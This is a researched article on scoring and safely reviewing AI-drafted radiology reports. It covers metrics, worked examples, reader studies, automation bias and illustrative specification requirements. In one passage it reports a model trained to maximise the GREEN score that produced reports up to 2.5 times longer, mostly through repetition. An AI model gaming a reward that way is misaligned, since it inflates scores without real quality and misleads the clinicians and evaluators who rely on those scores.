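*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes the score as the mean of the entity F1 and the relation F1. "Cervical spondylosis" also scored zero here.

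In 2023, researchers had six radiologists check how well whole-report scores caught errors. According to Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, the scores measured some clinical errors incorrectly and missed others. To address this, the researchers developed RadCliQ, which uses a statistical model to combine several older scores into one, so it cannot detect an error that all of them miss.

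GREEN, the 2024 score that ConRad used as its training reward, relies on a language model to count matched findings and clinically significant errors. The score is matches / (matches + errors).

Two newer measures also take account of how much each finding matters. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, leave out normal findings and give each abnormal one a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it changes treatment but can wait, 0.25 if it is minor and 0 if it is expected at the patient's age. If the draft describes its correct findings without significant mistakes, the score is

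(weight of correct findings − weight of fabricated findings) / weight of all findings in the original.

A draft that calls an abnormal chest normal scores zero. If the fabrications outweigh the correct findings, the score is negative, and a further formula keeps it above −1. In RadMatch, a language model extracts the findings from each report, matches them and grades the differences. Its main result is a count instead of a ratio, the number of significant errors per report.

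### Two drafts against one original

Suppose the original report reads "Large left pneumothorax. Normal heart. No pleural effusion." Draft A reads "Normal heart. No pleural effusion." Draft B reads "Large left pneumothorax. Cardiac silhouette not enlarged. No pleural effusion." Draft A omits the pneumothorax, an error that could kill the patient. Draft B is correct and differs from the original only in how it describes the normal heart.

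| Score | Draft A, misses the pneumothorax | Draft B, rewords the heart |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CRIMSON | 0 | 1.00 |
| RadMatch, significant errors | 1 | 0 |

These are hand calculations that assume the software reads every sentence correctly. For ROUGE-L, all five words of draft A appear in the same order in the eight-word original, so its score is 2 × 5 / (5 + 8). Draft B has ten words but shares only six with the original. For RadGraph, the original contains seven entities and four relations. Draft A reproduces four of the entities and two of the relations and adds nothing, while draft B loses points for "cardiac", "silhouette" and "enlarged". Draft A, the dangerous one, scores higher on both metrics.

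The other three separate the drafts correctly, but only if the judge recognises the rewording. Baharoon and colleagues tested this with 30 cases in which three cardiothoracic radiologists had agreed how to rank the drafts. GREEN got 10 right, including one of the three about paraphrase and none of the three about clinical significance. RadGraph F1 got 5 right and CRIMSON all 30. CRIMSON's developers built the test around the qualities they wanted in a score, so its perfect result is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. The test was also strict, requiring equally good drafts to score within 0.01 of each other.

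GREEN's advantage shrinks in longer reports. If the original had eight more normal statements and draft A repeated them all, draft A would score 10 / (10 + 1) = 0.91 and clear a pass mark of 0.9 despite missing the pneumothorax. *RadAgent* (2026), a paper on chest CT, found that GREEN can also drop sharply when a draft concentrates on abnormal findings and the original lists many normal ones. Corbière and colleagues cite a project that trained a model to maximise GREEN and got reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

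CRIMSON avoids this by not scoring statements of normal findings, but some of those statements matter. If a doctor orders a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lung, "No pulmonary embolism" is the answer to the doctor's question, yet a draft could omit it without lowering its CRIMSON score. RadMatch counts that omission as a critical error.

CRIMSON also gives substantial credit to a finding reported on the wrong side. A matched finding of weight w with one significant mistake in its description earns w × w / (w + 0.5), so "Large right pneumothorax" would score 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 against the original above. Baharoon and colleagues argue that a partly correct finding still directs the radiologist to the abnormality. That is reasonable if the radiologist notices the mistake. If not, the doctor could put the drain into the healthy side, so a specification should not give this error two-thirds credit.

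### How closely the newest scores follow radiologists

Researchers usually test a score by checking whether it ranks drafts as radiologists do. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of drafts that the score and the radiologists put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means agreement on 90% of pairs, and 0.5 means agreement on 75%. The most common test set is ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 drafts.

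| Score | Kendall's tau on ReXVal |
|---|---|
| RadCliQ | 0.62 |
| GREEN | 0.64 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 |
| SPEC-CXR | 0.78 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 |
| Radiologists compared with one another | 0.81 |

The figures for RadCliQ, GREEN and SPEC-CXR come from *SPEC-CXR*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues, and the rest come from Corbière and colleagues. Each group's method came first in its own comparison, and both groups work mainly for companies, Lunit in Seoul and Raidium in Paris respectively.

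ReXVal makes the newest scores look better than they are because its "drafts" are old reports of other patients, many of which differ so much from the original that they are easy to rank. On 624 texts written by drafting models, RadMatch's tau for significant errors was 0.52, still more than twice the best earlier result. On a new set of 300 altered CT reports, its tau was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON and 0.40 between radiologists.

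Matching the radiologists is a weak standard when they agree so little with each other. On the CT reports, the tau between them was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones, so they disagreed more about which errors matter than about which exist. Radiologists who checked RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 studies also disputed significance more often. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed with only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings. A specification that limits "significant errors" should therefore list which errors count as significant, whether software or a radiologist does the counting.

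More complex scoring methods have not agreed much more closely with radiologists. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that two recent fine-grained methods agreed with radiologists no better than GREEN did, and that asking an LLM judge directly for a score worked best. Corbière and colleagues found that their three-stage tool, RadMatch, agreed with radiologists about as well as the same language model did when asked only for the number of significant errors. The stages are still worth having, because a radiologist can trace each counted error to a pair of findings and overrule it.

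A high tau also doesn't show that a judge's error counts are accurate. Ranking is enough for comparing two versions, but a pass mark needs accurate counts too. A judge that found exactly half the errors in every draft would rank the drafts perfectly and have a tau of 1, but it would pass a system with twice the permitted errors. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* found that judges misestimate error counts and have particular difficulty when a draft omits several findings.

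Scores can even depend on the hospital's writing style. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) took 240 chest X-ray reports from six countries and used GPT-4 to rewrite them in a standard style and then insert errors. They scored each faulty version against the original report and against the restyled one, which had the same content. At every hospital, six of the seven scores were significantly better when the styles matched. The exception was FineRadScore, which used GPT-4 to compare the reports line by line. Three of the researchers had also helped to develop FineRadScore, and GPT-4 had written the faulty versions. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language-model judges penalise differences in style too heavily. A system could therefore pass at a hospital whose reports resemble its training data but fail at one whose radiologists write in abbreviations,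 even if its drafts were equally accurate.

### A fixed text that passes

Corbière and colleagues also scored a fixed report that describes everything as normal for every patient. On IU-Xray, a collection of mostly normal chest X-rays, this report averaged 0.38 significant errors, compared with 0.37 for the best of ten drafting models. A report written without using the image would therefore meet a pass mark of "at most 0.5 significant errors per report".

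On MIMIC-CXR, whose emergency and hospital patients have more abnormalities, the fixed text had 2.53 errors and the best model had 2.08. Only three of the ten models were significantly better than the fixed text. The models did worse on CT, where they made significantly more errors than the fixed text in 38 of 41 tests, each pairing one model with one dataset. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those whose original report described a prostate.

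These were mostly openly available research models, so commercial products may do better. Some of the unsupported claims may also be real findings that the original report left out. On two of the CT datasets, however, 43% to 69% of the best model's unsupported claims would have to be such findings for it to match the fixed text. Manufacturers should have to publish the fixed text's result beside their own, since 0.5 errors per report could be excellent on one set of patients and useless on another.

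### Rare findings in an average

Averaging scores across reports can hide a dangerous weakness, even if each score is accurate. Suppose every report has ten findings, 1% of patients have a pneumothorax, and the system misses every pneumothorax but makes no other errors. Each report with a missed pneumothorax gets a GREEN score of 9/10, and the average across all reports is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999.

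Entity-level evaluation avoids this by scoring each finding separately. Lee and colleagues defined 122 entities (89 findings and 33 diagnoses). A language model records whether each one is correctly present, missing or fabricated, and whether its location, severity and comparison agree with the original. Every entity then gets its own F1, so good scores on normal hearts can't hide a poor score on pneumothorax. When the researchers grouped the entities into 15 categories and tested three drafting models on MIMIC-CXR, even the best model had an F1 below 0.2 in nine categories. Med-Gemini did best overall but was worse than the others on bones and joints, which would matter to a radiologist in a trauma department.

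The three models are now old. The software that extracts the entities also makes mistakes. It agreed with a manual check of 50 report pairs on 91.8% of judgements about presence but only 75.3% of those about comparison, so the grounding requirement's separate tests are better for comparisons with a prior study. Rare entities also need more cases than a random sample supplies, so an F1 based on three pneumothoraces gives no more assurance than the average it replaces.

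### Harrison.ai's six pillars

Harrison.ai accepts much of this criticism, including for its own main measure, the Findings-Diagnosis score. That score gives no credit to a draft that reverses a finding, which is an improvement on word overlap. But Mall describes a case in which it marked a correct answer wrong because the model wrote that a stent "has slipped out of its original position" instead of "migrated". In its technical report, the company proposes a replacement called C6. It scores a draft on six pillars, each with a score pᵢ, and combines them as

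Credibility = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

where the hospital or developer can adjust the weights wᵢ to the setting. In the example below, the scores and the emergency weights are invented.

| Pillar | What it measures | Score | Equal weights | Emergency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the draft includes all the findings it should | 1.0 | 1/6 | 0.3 |
| Correctness | Whether the reported findings are true | 0.4 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
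| Comprehensiveness | Whether there is enough detail to act on | 1.0 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Care | How far any errors endanger the patient | 1.0 | 1/6 | 0.3 |
| Coherence | Whether the text is clear and consistent | 1.0 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Conformity | Whether the style suits the institution | 1.0 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| **Credibility** | | | **0.90** | **0.94** |

With equal weights, a draft full of false findings gets 0.90. Mall and colleagues suggest giving Care and Coverage priority in emergency triage, which raises the same draft's score to 0.94. Dangerous fabrications should lower the Care score as well, but a draft with 0.4 for Care and 1.0 for everything else also gets 0.90 with equal weights. In both cases, high scores for style and clarity offset errors that could harm someone.

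A pass mark based on C6 therefore needs a minimum for each pillar, and the specification has to fix the weights before the test. The minimum should apply to individual drafts, because an average of 0.9 could mean that one draft in ten is entirely wrong. For example, the specification could require 98% of drafts to score at least 0.9 on Correctness. Particular findings would still need their own limits, since a draft that omits one of ten findings scores about 0.9 on a simple measure of Coverage whether the missing finding is a pneumothorax or an old rib fracture.

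C6 is still in development. Harrison.ai has published the six questions but no rules for scoring the answers and no evidence that the scores agree with radiologists' judgments. It plans to release C6 as an open tool, which would let others test it on models that Harrison.ai didn't make.

### Acceptability ratings

Radiologists can rate drafts directly against the images, without treating an original report as the right answer. Original reports can be wrong too, so Kontogeorgis and colleagues had their radiologists judge them against the images by the same criteria as the drafts.

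The largest such exercise is the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, which Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran at the college's annual meeting. According to a press release on Business Wire, 113 radiologists made 2,840 blinded evaluations of 117 reports. The acceptability rates given earlier, 65.4% for drafts from Harrison.Rad 1 and 79.6% for radiologists' reports, come from these evaluations.

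The American College of Radiology invited people to take part on their phones or at a booth, and offered a trophy to the state chapter with the highest participation. A thin pneumothorax is hard to see on a phone, so some raters may have accepted reports they would have rejected at work. The gap of 14 points is more informative than either percentage, because both kinds of report were rated under the same conditions. Harrison.ai has publicised the results but didn't organise the challenge. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* calls the results preliminary, and Mall and colleagues' technical report cites the organisers' website for them, not a peer-reviewed paper.

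Eun Kyoung Hong's peer-reviewed comparison of four models found a far wider range. She told the Radiological Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays* that acceptability rates ranged from 28% to 67% and hallucination rates from 5% to 55%. These rounded figures are consistent with the fabrication rates of 5.7% to 53.8% that Harrison.ai had taken from her paper, so the range now has a source other than Harrison.ai, whose model had the best result. The readers also differed considerably. According to Mall and colleagues, all of them preferred Harrison.Rad 1, but one chose it 39.2% of the time and another 66.5%. A test with two or three readers could therefore give quite different results depending on who they are.

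The definition of "acceptable" can matter even more than the choice of readers. In a *Radiology* study by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues, seven thoracic radiologists rated reports from KARA-CXR, Soombit.ai's drafting model. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* gives the results.

| Measure | Drafts from KARA-CXR | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, allowing minor revision | 88.4% | 89.2% |
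| Acceptable without revision | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for X-rays with a referable abnormality | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity | 81% | 93.6% |

The drafts are as good as the radiologists' reports if the specification allows minor revision, but nine points worse if it doesn't. According to ReachMD, the study also included X-rays from an intensive care unit, but the direct comparison with radiologists' reports covered only an emergency department, health checkups and a public outpatient collection. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about intensive care, and its combined result may not hold in each of the three settings it covered.

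The last two rows show why acceptability cannot replace a limit on omissions. The radiologists' reports identified 59.4% of the X-rays with a referable abnormality, yet the panel accepted 89.2% of the reports. Both figures are possible because, if a quarter of patients had such an abnormality, missing 41% of those cases would affect only about 10% of all reports. The drafts missed fewer abnormal X-rays but raised more false alarms, and an overall acceptability rating shows neither difference.

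### Comparing versions with a score

A score is most useful for comparing an old version with a new one on the same cases, because style, difficult patients and errors in the original reports then affect both versions in much the same way. The judge must also stay the same. Corbière and colleagues use an open model that runs on the hospital's own computers, partly because the hospital can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Agreement with radiologists was broadly similar with six other judges, including the much larger GPT-6 Astra, but it fell to 0.17 on the CT reports with the small MedGemma 1.5.

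The 600 fixed cases in the degradation requirement are enough to catch a large regression. If the difference in significant errors per report between two versions has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√600, or about 0.04, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 0.11 errors per report. But if six of the 600 patients have a pneumothorax and the new version misses them all, the average rises by only 0.01. The test would very probably not detect this, so the specification needs a separate test for each dangerous finding.

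An illustrative requirement for draft reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults could combine these tests as follows.

Before each update, the manufacturer runs both versions on the hospital's 600 fixed cases and counts significant errors with the same judge, prompt and list of errors. It also reports the count for a fixed normal text. If the new version makes over 0.1 more significant errors per report than the old one, the update is put on hold until two radiologists have checked the 50 drafts that worsened most. A better score does not offset a failure in another test.

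For each dangerous finding on the hospital's list, such as pneumothorax, the manufacturer also runs the new version on 60 studies in which radiologists have confirmed the finding. All 60 drafts must report it.

Before the system's first use, ten radiologists with no ties to the manufacturer rate drafts and radiologists' reports of the same studies on diagnostic monitors, without knowing which is which. They rate a text as acceptable if they would sign it without revision. In each department that will use the system, the acceptability rate for drafts must be at most five percentage points below the rate for radiologists' reports, based on the lower 95% bound on the difference. If any of these tests fails, the head of radiology keeps the old version in use, or keeps drafting switched off if there is no old version.

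## Radiologist review as a safety requirement

A system that meets every requirement above can still put a serious error in a draft, which the radiologist then has to catch before signing. Vendors rely heavily on this step. Aidoc lists automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output, among the known risks of AI reporting, and promises to preserve "clinician oversight and final approval". According to a footnote in an announcement by a2z Radiology AI (2026), the physician "independently reviews the complete study". In the same announcement, the company's chief executive says a2z-Drafter provides "a structured starting point for the report". These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a radiologist who starts from the software's findings is no longer reading the study independently.

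Assurances like these set no minimum for the catch rate, the share of draft errors that the radiologist notices and corrects. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and radiologists catch 80% of them, 1% of signed reports contain one (5% × 0.2). If they catch only half, the figure is 2.5%. A hospital that counts on review as a safeguard is therefore making a numerical claim that it can test.

### Time saved with drafts

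*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, the study of drafts in clinical use mentioned earlier, took place at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in Illinois, between November 2023 and April 2024. It compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the tool. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, but did not change significantly among similar radiologists who had no drafts. In *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025), Samir Abboud, one of the researchers, said that for him and his colleagues the tool "doubled our efficiency", which would mean it halved the time they needed. Some users may have gained that much, but a hospital should measure the time saved rather than rely on radiologists'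 impressions.

The Northwestern researchers found no loss of accuracy. Radiologists rated 400 reports that had started as drafts and 400 that had not, without knowing which were which, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The hospitals later issued corrections to 17 reports written with drafts and 16 written without. Both results are reassuring but weak. With 400 reports in each group, a simple count of serious errors would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to about 6%, and would probably miss a rise to 3%. Corrections include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The study was also not randomised, and radiologists could choose whether to open the draft, so they may have used it more often for simple studies.

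Reader studies outside the clinic have found larger time savings. MedImaging International's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* (2025) reports that radiologists in the AIRead study took 19.8 seconds per image with drafts and 34.2 without, a saving of 42%. Their sensitivity to some findings also rose, from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai claims that a pilot study showed a 49% reduction in reporting time (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%), but the company is the only source for that figure. These studies didn't all time the same task. Readers in an experiment also have no phone calls or waiting patients, so a hospital should expect a saving closer to Northwestern's.

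A newer short summary, *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026), reports an evaluation of Aidoc's First Read on over 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images. When clinicians used its drafts, there were 45% fewer clinically significant discrepancies on CT and 31% fewer on X-rays. The summary names neither the researchers nor a journal, and the study did not appear to be public in early December 2026. The percentages are relative, so a 45% fall could mean a drop from 2% to 1.1% or from 10% to 5.5%, and a net fall can include new errors that the drafts introduced. If the result holds up, it is very good news for drafting, but nobody can yet use it to set a limit in a specification.

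### Planted errors

None of these results is a catch rate, and researchers can't calculate one from ordinary reports. At Northwestern, software that searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces missed 9 of the 33 that radiologists had reported. The 33 would not include any pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist missed. To measure the catch rate, researchers need to know which errors a draft contains, and the simplest way to know is to insert the errors themselves.

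Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested AI-drafted chest CT reports in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. They had GPT-4 write drafts for 20 scans from the original reports and add one to three errors to half of them. A radiologist and two residents each reported ten scans from a draft and ten from a standard template. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds without drafts to 435 with them. Signed reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, but this difference was not statistically significant.

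Acosta and colleagues do not report how many planted errors survived, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The 30 reports averaged 0.27 significant errors each, or 8 in total. About 15 of the 30 drafts had planted errors, totaling between 15 and 45. If all 8 significant errors were planted, then 18% to 53% of the planted errors survived as significant ones. If the readers made some of the 8 themselves, the share was lower. The study is therefore compatible with catch rates as different as 50% and 90%. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI or had co-founded it.

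Research on related tasks gives firmer numbers, shown in the table below. The proofreading figures come from experiments cited in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which also covers clinical documents outside radiology. The nodule figures come from *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), and the mammography figure comes from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

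| Task | Kind of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading radiology reports | Planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and swapped sides | 89.3% by senior radiologists, 80.0% by attendings and residents |
| Proofreading radiology reports | Missing words that the rest of the text gives away | 61.8% on average, 42% to 92% depending on the reader |
| Reading chest X-rays with AI | False alarms for lung nodules | 54% to 59% |
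| Checking clinical documents against their source | Omissions | 50.4% |
| Reading mammograms with AI | Cancers that the AI missed | 39% |
| Reviewing clinical documents | Planted omissions and false statements | About a quarter to a third |

Radiologists reduced the AI's false-positive rate from 5.8–27.6% to 2.4–12.6%. The nodule row is calculated from these two ranges, assuming that their lower ends correspond to each other and so do their upper ends.

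Readers did best when the text revealed the error, as with a misspelling or a finding that switches sides between two sentences. They did much worse when they had to find something in the image that the AI had missed. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, also says that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. In the last row of the table, though, physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, so the gap may not exist for every kind of document. If a specification uses a catch rate of 80% for all errors, that figure probably comes from the easiest task, which is finding errors that the text reveals.

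Catch rates may also fall as errors accumulate. Corbière and colleagues had radiologists look for mistakes in altered CT reports, without the pressure of waiting patients. Even so, the radiologists logged an average of only 4.2 errors in reports with five to seven planted errors, compared with 1.3 in reports with one or two.

In the first proofreading experiment, the fastest reader took 25.1 seconds to check the text of one report, without any image. In the AIRead study, radiologists spent 19.8 seconds on the image and the report together. The proofread reports were probably longer than a typical chest X-ray report, but it still seems unlikely that the AIRead readers checked every statement.

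### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a person's own judgement, whether the answer comes from a trainee or a machine. Automation bias is specific to machines. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the idea comes from aviation research, and the bias also involves disregarding information that contradicts the machine. A radiologist who reads "No pneumothorax" before looking at the lung may be subject to both biases.

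The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
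|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. The exact numbers don't transfer to draft reports. Some errors in a draft, such as a missed large pneumothorax, should be easier to spot than a BI-RADS category that is off by one, since neighbouring categories can both be defensible. On the other hand, suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and radiologists may be less watchful with a product that is nearly always right.

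The 2026 mammography study also measured where readers looked. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the study's 60 mammograms included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 false alarms. Median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, and AuntMinnie reports that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. A missing mark was enough to draw their attention elsewhere, and a draft report stating that the finding is absent could have an even stronger effect.

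The AIRead study found a weaker version of the same effect. Without drafts, the five radiologists' sensitivity for abnormalities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% and their specificity from 84.9% to 93.4%. With drafts, the ranges were 71.1% to 80.8% and 85.2% to 87.3%. The weakest readers found far more abnormalities, while the highest sensitivity hardly changed. But the reader whose specificity had been 93.4% must have lost at least six points, since nobody scored above 87.3% with drafts. Patients would probably welcome this trade-off in a department with several weak readers, but not in one where everyone already reads well.

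Radiologists' trust can also grow faster than the software improves. In a second study by Eun Kyoung Hong's group, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts, which cut their reading time by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). They accepted a rising share of drafts unchanged as the study went on. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* quotes the researchers as saying this suggests "growing confidence". As with a fall in edits, it could also mean that the radiologists checked less, so a specification should never treat a rising acceptance rate as proof of quality.

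AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians who received predictions from a deliberately biased model were right 61.7% of the time. Adding an explanation of each prediction raised this to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. Expertise seems to help more. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a Korean study with ten readers and 100 chest cases, which suggested that expertise protects against persuasive but incorrect reasoning. A specification should therefore state who may sign drafts, because the rate at which thoracic radiologists catch errors is no evidence of how many a resident on a night shift would catch.

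### Errors that look right

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by five FDA scientists, proposes defining a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the user. An obvious error that the user can trace to a known fault does not count. Hallucinations are impactful if they harm the device's performance at its task and benign if they make no significant difference to it.

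Hallucination in Granstedt's sense differs from fabrication because it depends on whether the error could deceive the reader. If a report says "Pacemaker in place" and the image contains no pacemaker, the statement is a fabrication, but it is hardly a hallucination for a radiologist, who will see the error at once. For a doctor who reads only the text, it is both. Writing "Small left effusion" for a small effusion on the right might deceive either reader.

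A model that makes fewer errors can do more harm if the remaining errors are harder to notice. Suppose the old version of a drafting system makes serious errors in 5% of drafts and radiologists catch 80% of them, so 1% of signed reports contain one. The new version makes serious errors in only 3% of drafts, but they look so natural that radiologists catch only half, so 1.5% of signed reports contain one. The manufacturer can truthfully announce that serious errors in drafts fell by 40%, even though serious errors in signed reports rose by 50%. To keep the rate in signed reports at 1%, radiologists would have to catch two-thirds of the new version's errors.

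Granstedt and colleagues illustrate this with a mock diagram rather than measurements, so the trend is possible but has not been observed. It is plausible because language models learn to write likely text, and developers notice and remove absurd errors first. But a better model may also make fewer subtle errors, which would reduce both the error rate and the harm. Testers can find out by planting each model version's real errors in draft reports and remeasuring how often radiologists catch them.

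The definition is an awkward basis for a limit because plausibility depends on the reader and the task. Counting hallucinations would require a reader study, and the count would change with the readers. A specification does better to limit all serious errors and set a separate minimum for the catch rate. The distinction between benign and impactful errors also needs care. Corbière and colleagues planted only errors that they considered clinically significant, yet of the false findings the radiologists logged, they graded 71% as insignificant. Granstedt and colleagues warn that a benign error can become impactful later, for example when a doctor bases a treatment on an old report that mentions a fracture the patient never had.

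### The radiologist with and without the draft

Developers can fairly reply that radiologists who work alone also make mistakes. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), experts reviewing abnormal X-rays from one dataset found 0.11 clinically significant errors per original report and 0.09 per AI draft. At Northwestern, an emergency department sent a patient home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, then called the patient back six hours later. The drafting software had detected the pneumothorax, but its alerts were hidden from staff during the test. A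 fair comparison is therefore between the reports radiologists sign when they use AI drafts and the reports they sign when they don't.

In an invented example of 1,000 studies, radiologists working alone make a serious error in 20. The AI drafts contain a serious error in 50 and are correct in the other 950.

| Serious errors in signed reports | Radiologist alone | With drafts, 80% caught | With drafts, 50% caught |
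|---|---|---|---|
| In the 950 studies with a correct draft | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| In the 50 studies with a wrong draft | 8 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 25 |

In both cases, the drafts prevent 12 errors. At a catch rate of 80%, they cause only two new ones and halve the total. At 50%, they cause 17 and make the reports worse than before. If d is the share of drafts with a serious error and u is the share of unaided reports with one, the draft helps only if the catch rate exceeds

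c = 1 − u/d.

With u = 2% and d = 5%, the threshold is 60%. The formula assumes that radiologists never spoil a correct draft, so the true threshold is somewhat higher. A single minimum won't suit every hospital, because the better a department's radiologists are without drafts, the larger the share of errors in drafts they have to catch for drafts to be worthwhile.

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* compared radiologists' diagnoses from brain MRI with and without help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. The help corrected a wrong diagnosis in 20.8% of cases but turned a right one into a wrong one in 4.8%, so accuracy rose from 77.2% to 93.2%. The model worked from written findings, so the study does not cover errors in reading the image.

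Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes a comparison on 3,856 CT scans in which radiologists didn't see the results of an Aidoc detection tool. Independent specialists settled disagreements between the two. The percentages in the article imply 195 confirmed aneurysms. Radiologists found 140 of them, including 30 that the software missed, and the software found 165. Radiologists who used the software perfectly would have found all 195. If they had simply copied it, they would have found 25 more than they did alone, but with 46 false alarms instead of about 11. A real department's results would fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how its radiologists treat the software's output. The comparison couldn't measure this because the radiologists never saw that output.

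The companies' most impressive figures also describe only what the AI drafts contained. Harrison.ai says that its drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports that models from Cognita, its AI laboratory, would have added about 40% more confirmed findings to reports that radiologists had written without AI. Mosaic's reviewers did not know whether a finding came from the model or the radiologist, which makes the result more credible. In both cases, patients benefit only if the radiologist keeps the correct additions and removes the false ones.

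Results with real readers are mixed. Eight readers interpreted 35 bedside chest X-rays more accurately when AI had filled in structured reports, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*, but half of them were residents or students. In a prospective study of four commercial chest X-ray tools, some radiologists read faster, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. A decisive trial would randomly show or hide the AI draft and have experts check the signed reports against the images. It would need about 2,300 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 2% to 1%. At three minutes a report, the experts would need 230 hours, which is reasonable for a manufacturer but not for a single hospital.

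### Making review a real check

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have the radiologist examine the image before seeing the draft. The radiologist could answer a few questions on screen, such as whether there is a pneumothorax and on which side, and the software would then show the draft and highlight any disagreement. This should help most with omissions, because the radiologist will have searched for the dangerous findings before seeing a draft that omits them. If the questions take ten seconds, that leaves about four of the 14 seconds that AIRead saved per image. The list of questions has to be short, because a full independent reading would take up all the time saved.

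A hospital can also run AI after the radiologist has signed the report. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes such a system, which compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports. It found clinically relevant misses in 0.1% of the X-rays, including pneumothoraces and lung nodules, but also flagged many discrepancies that someone had to sort through. Used this way, the software cannot influence the first reading, but it also saves radiologists no time on writing.

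Allowing drafts to be hidden is a compromise. At Northwestern, the draft was a template that radiologists could select or ignore. A department could hide drafts by default for the types of study in which radiologists catch few of the draft's errors, and show them for other types. Leaving the choice entirely to the radiologist is riskier, because radiologists who are tired and have a long list of studies to read have more reason to open the draft but less energy to check it.

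ConRad's developers suggest marking the statements in which the system has low confidence. This directs attention to likely errors but may draw it away from the rest of the report. Suppose radiologists catch 60% of errors in a draft without marks. With marks, they catch 90% of the errors in marked statements but only 40% of the others. If the marks cover 70% of all errors, the overall catch rate rises to 75%. If they cover only 30%, it falls to 55%. An omission has no sentence to mark, so marking will help little when a system's main fault is omissions. The software in Acosta and colleagues' pilot highlighted every abnormal statement, right or wrong, and could not mark omissions either.

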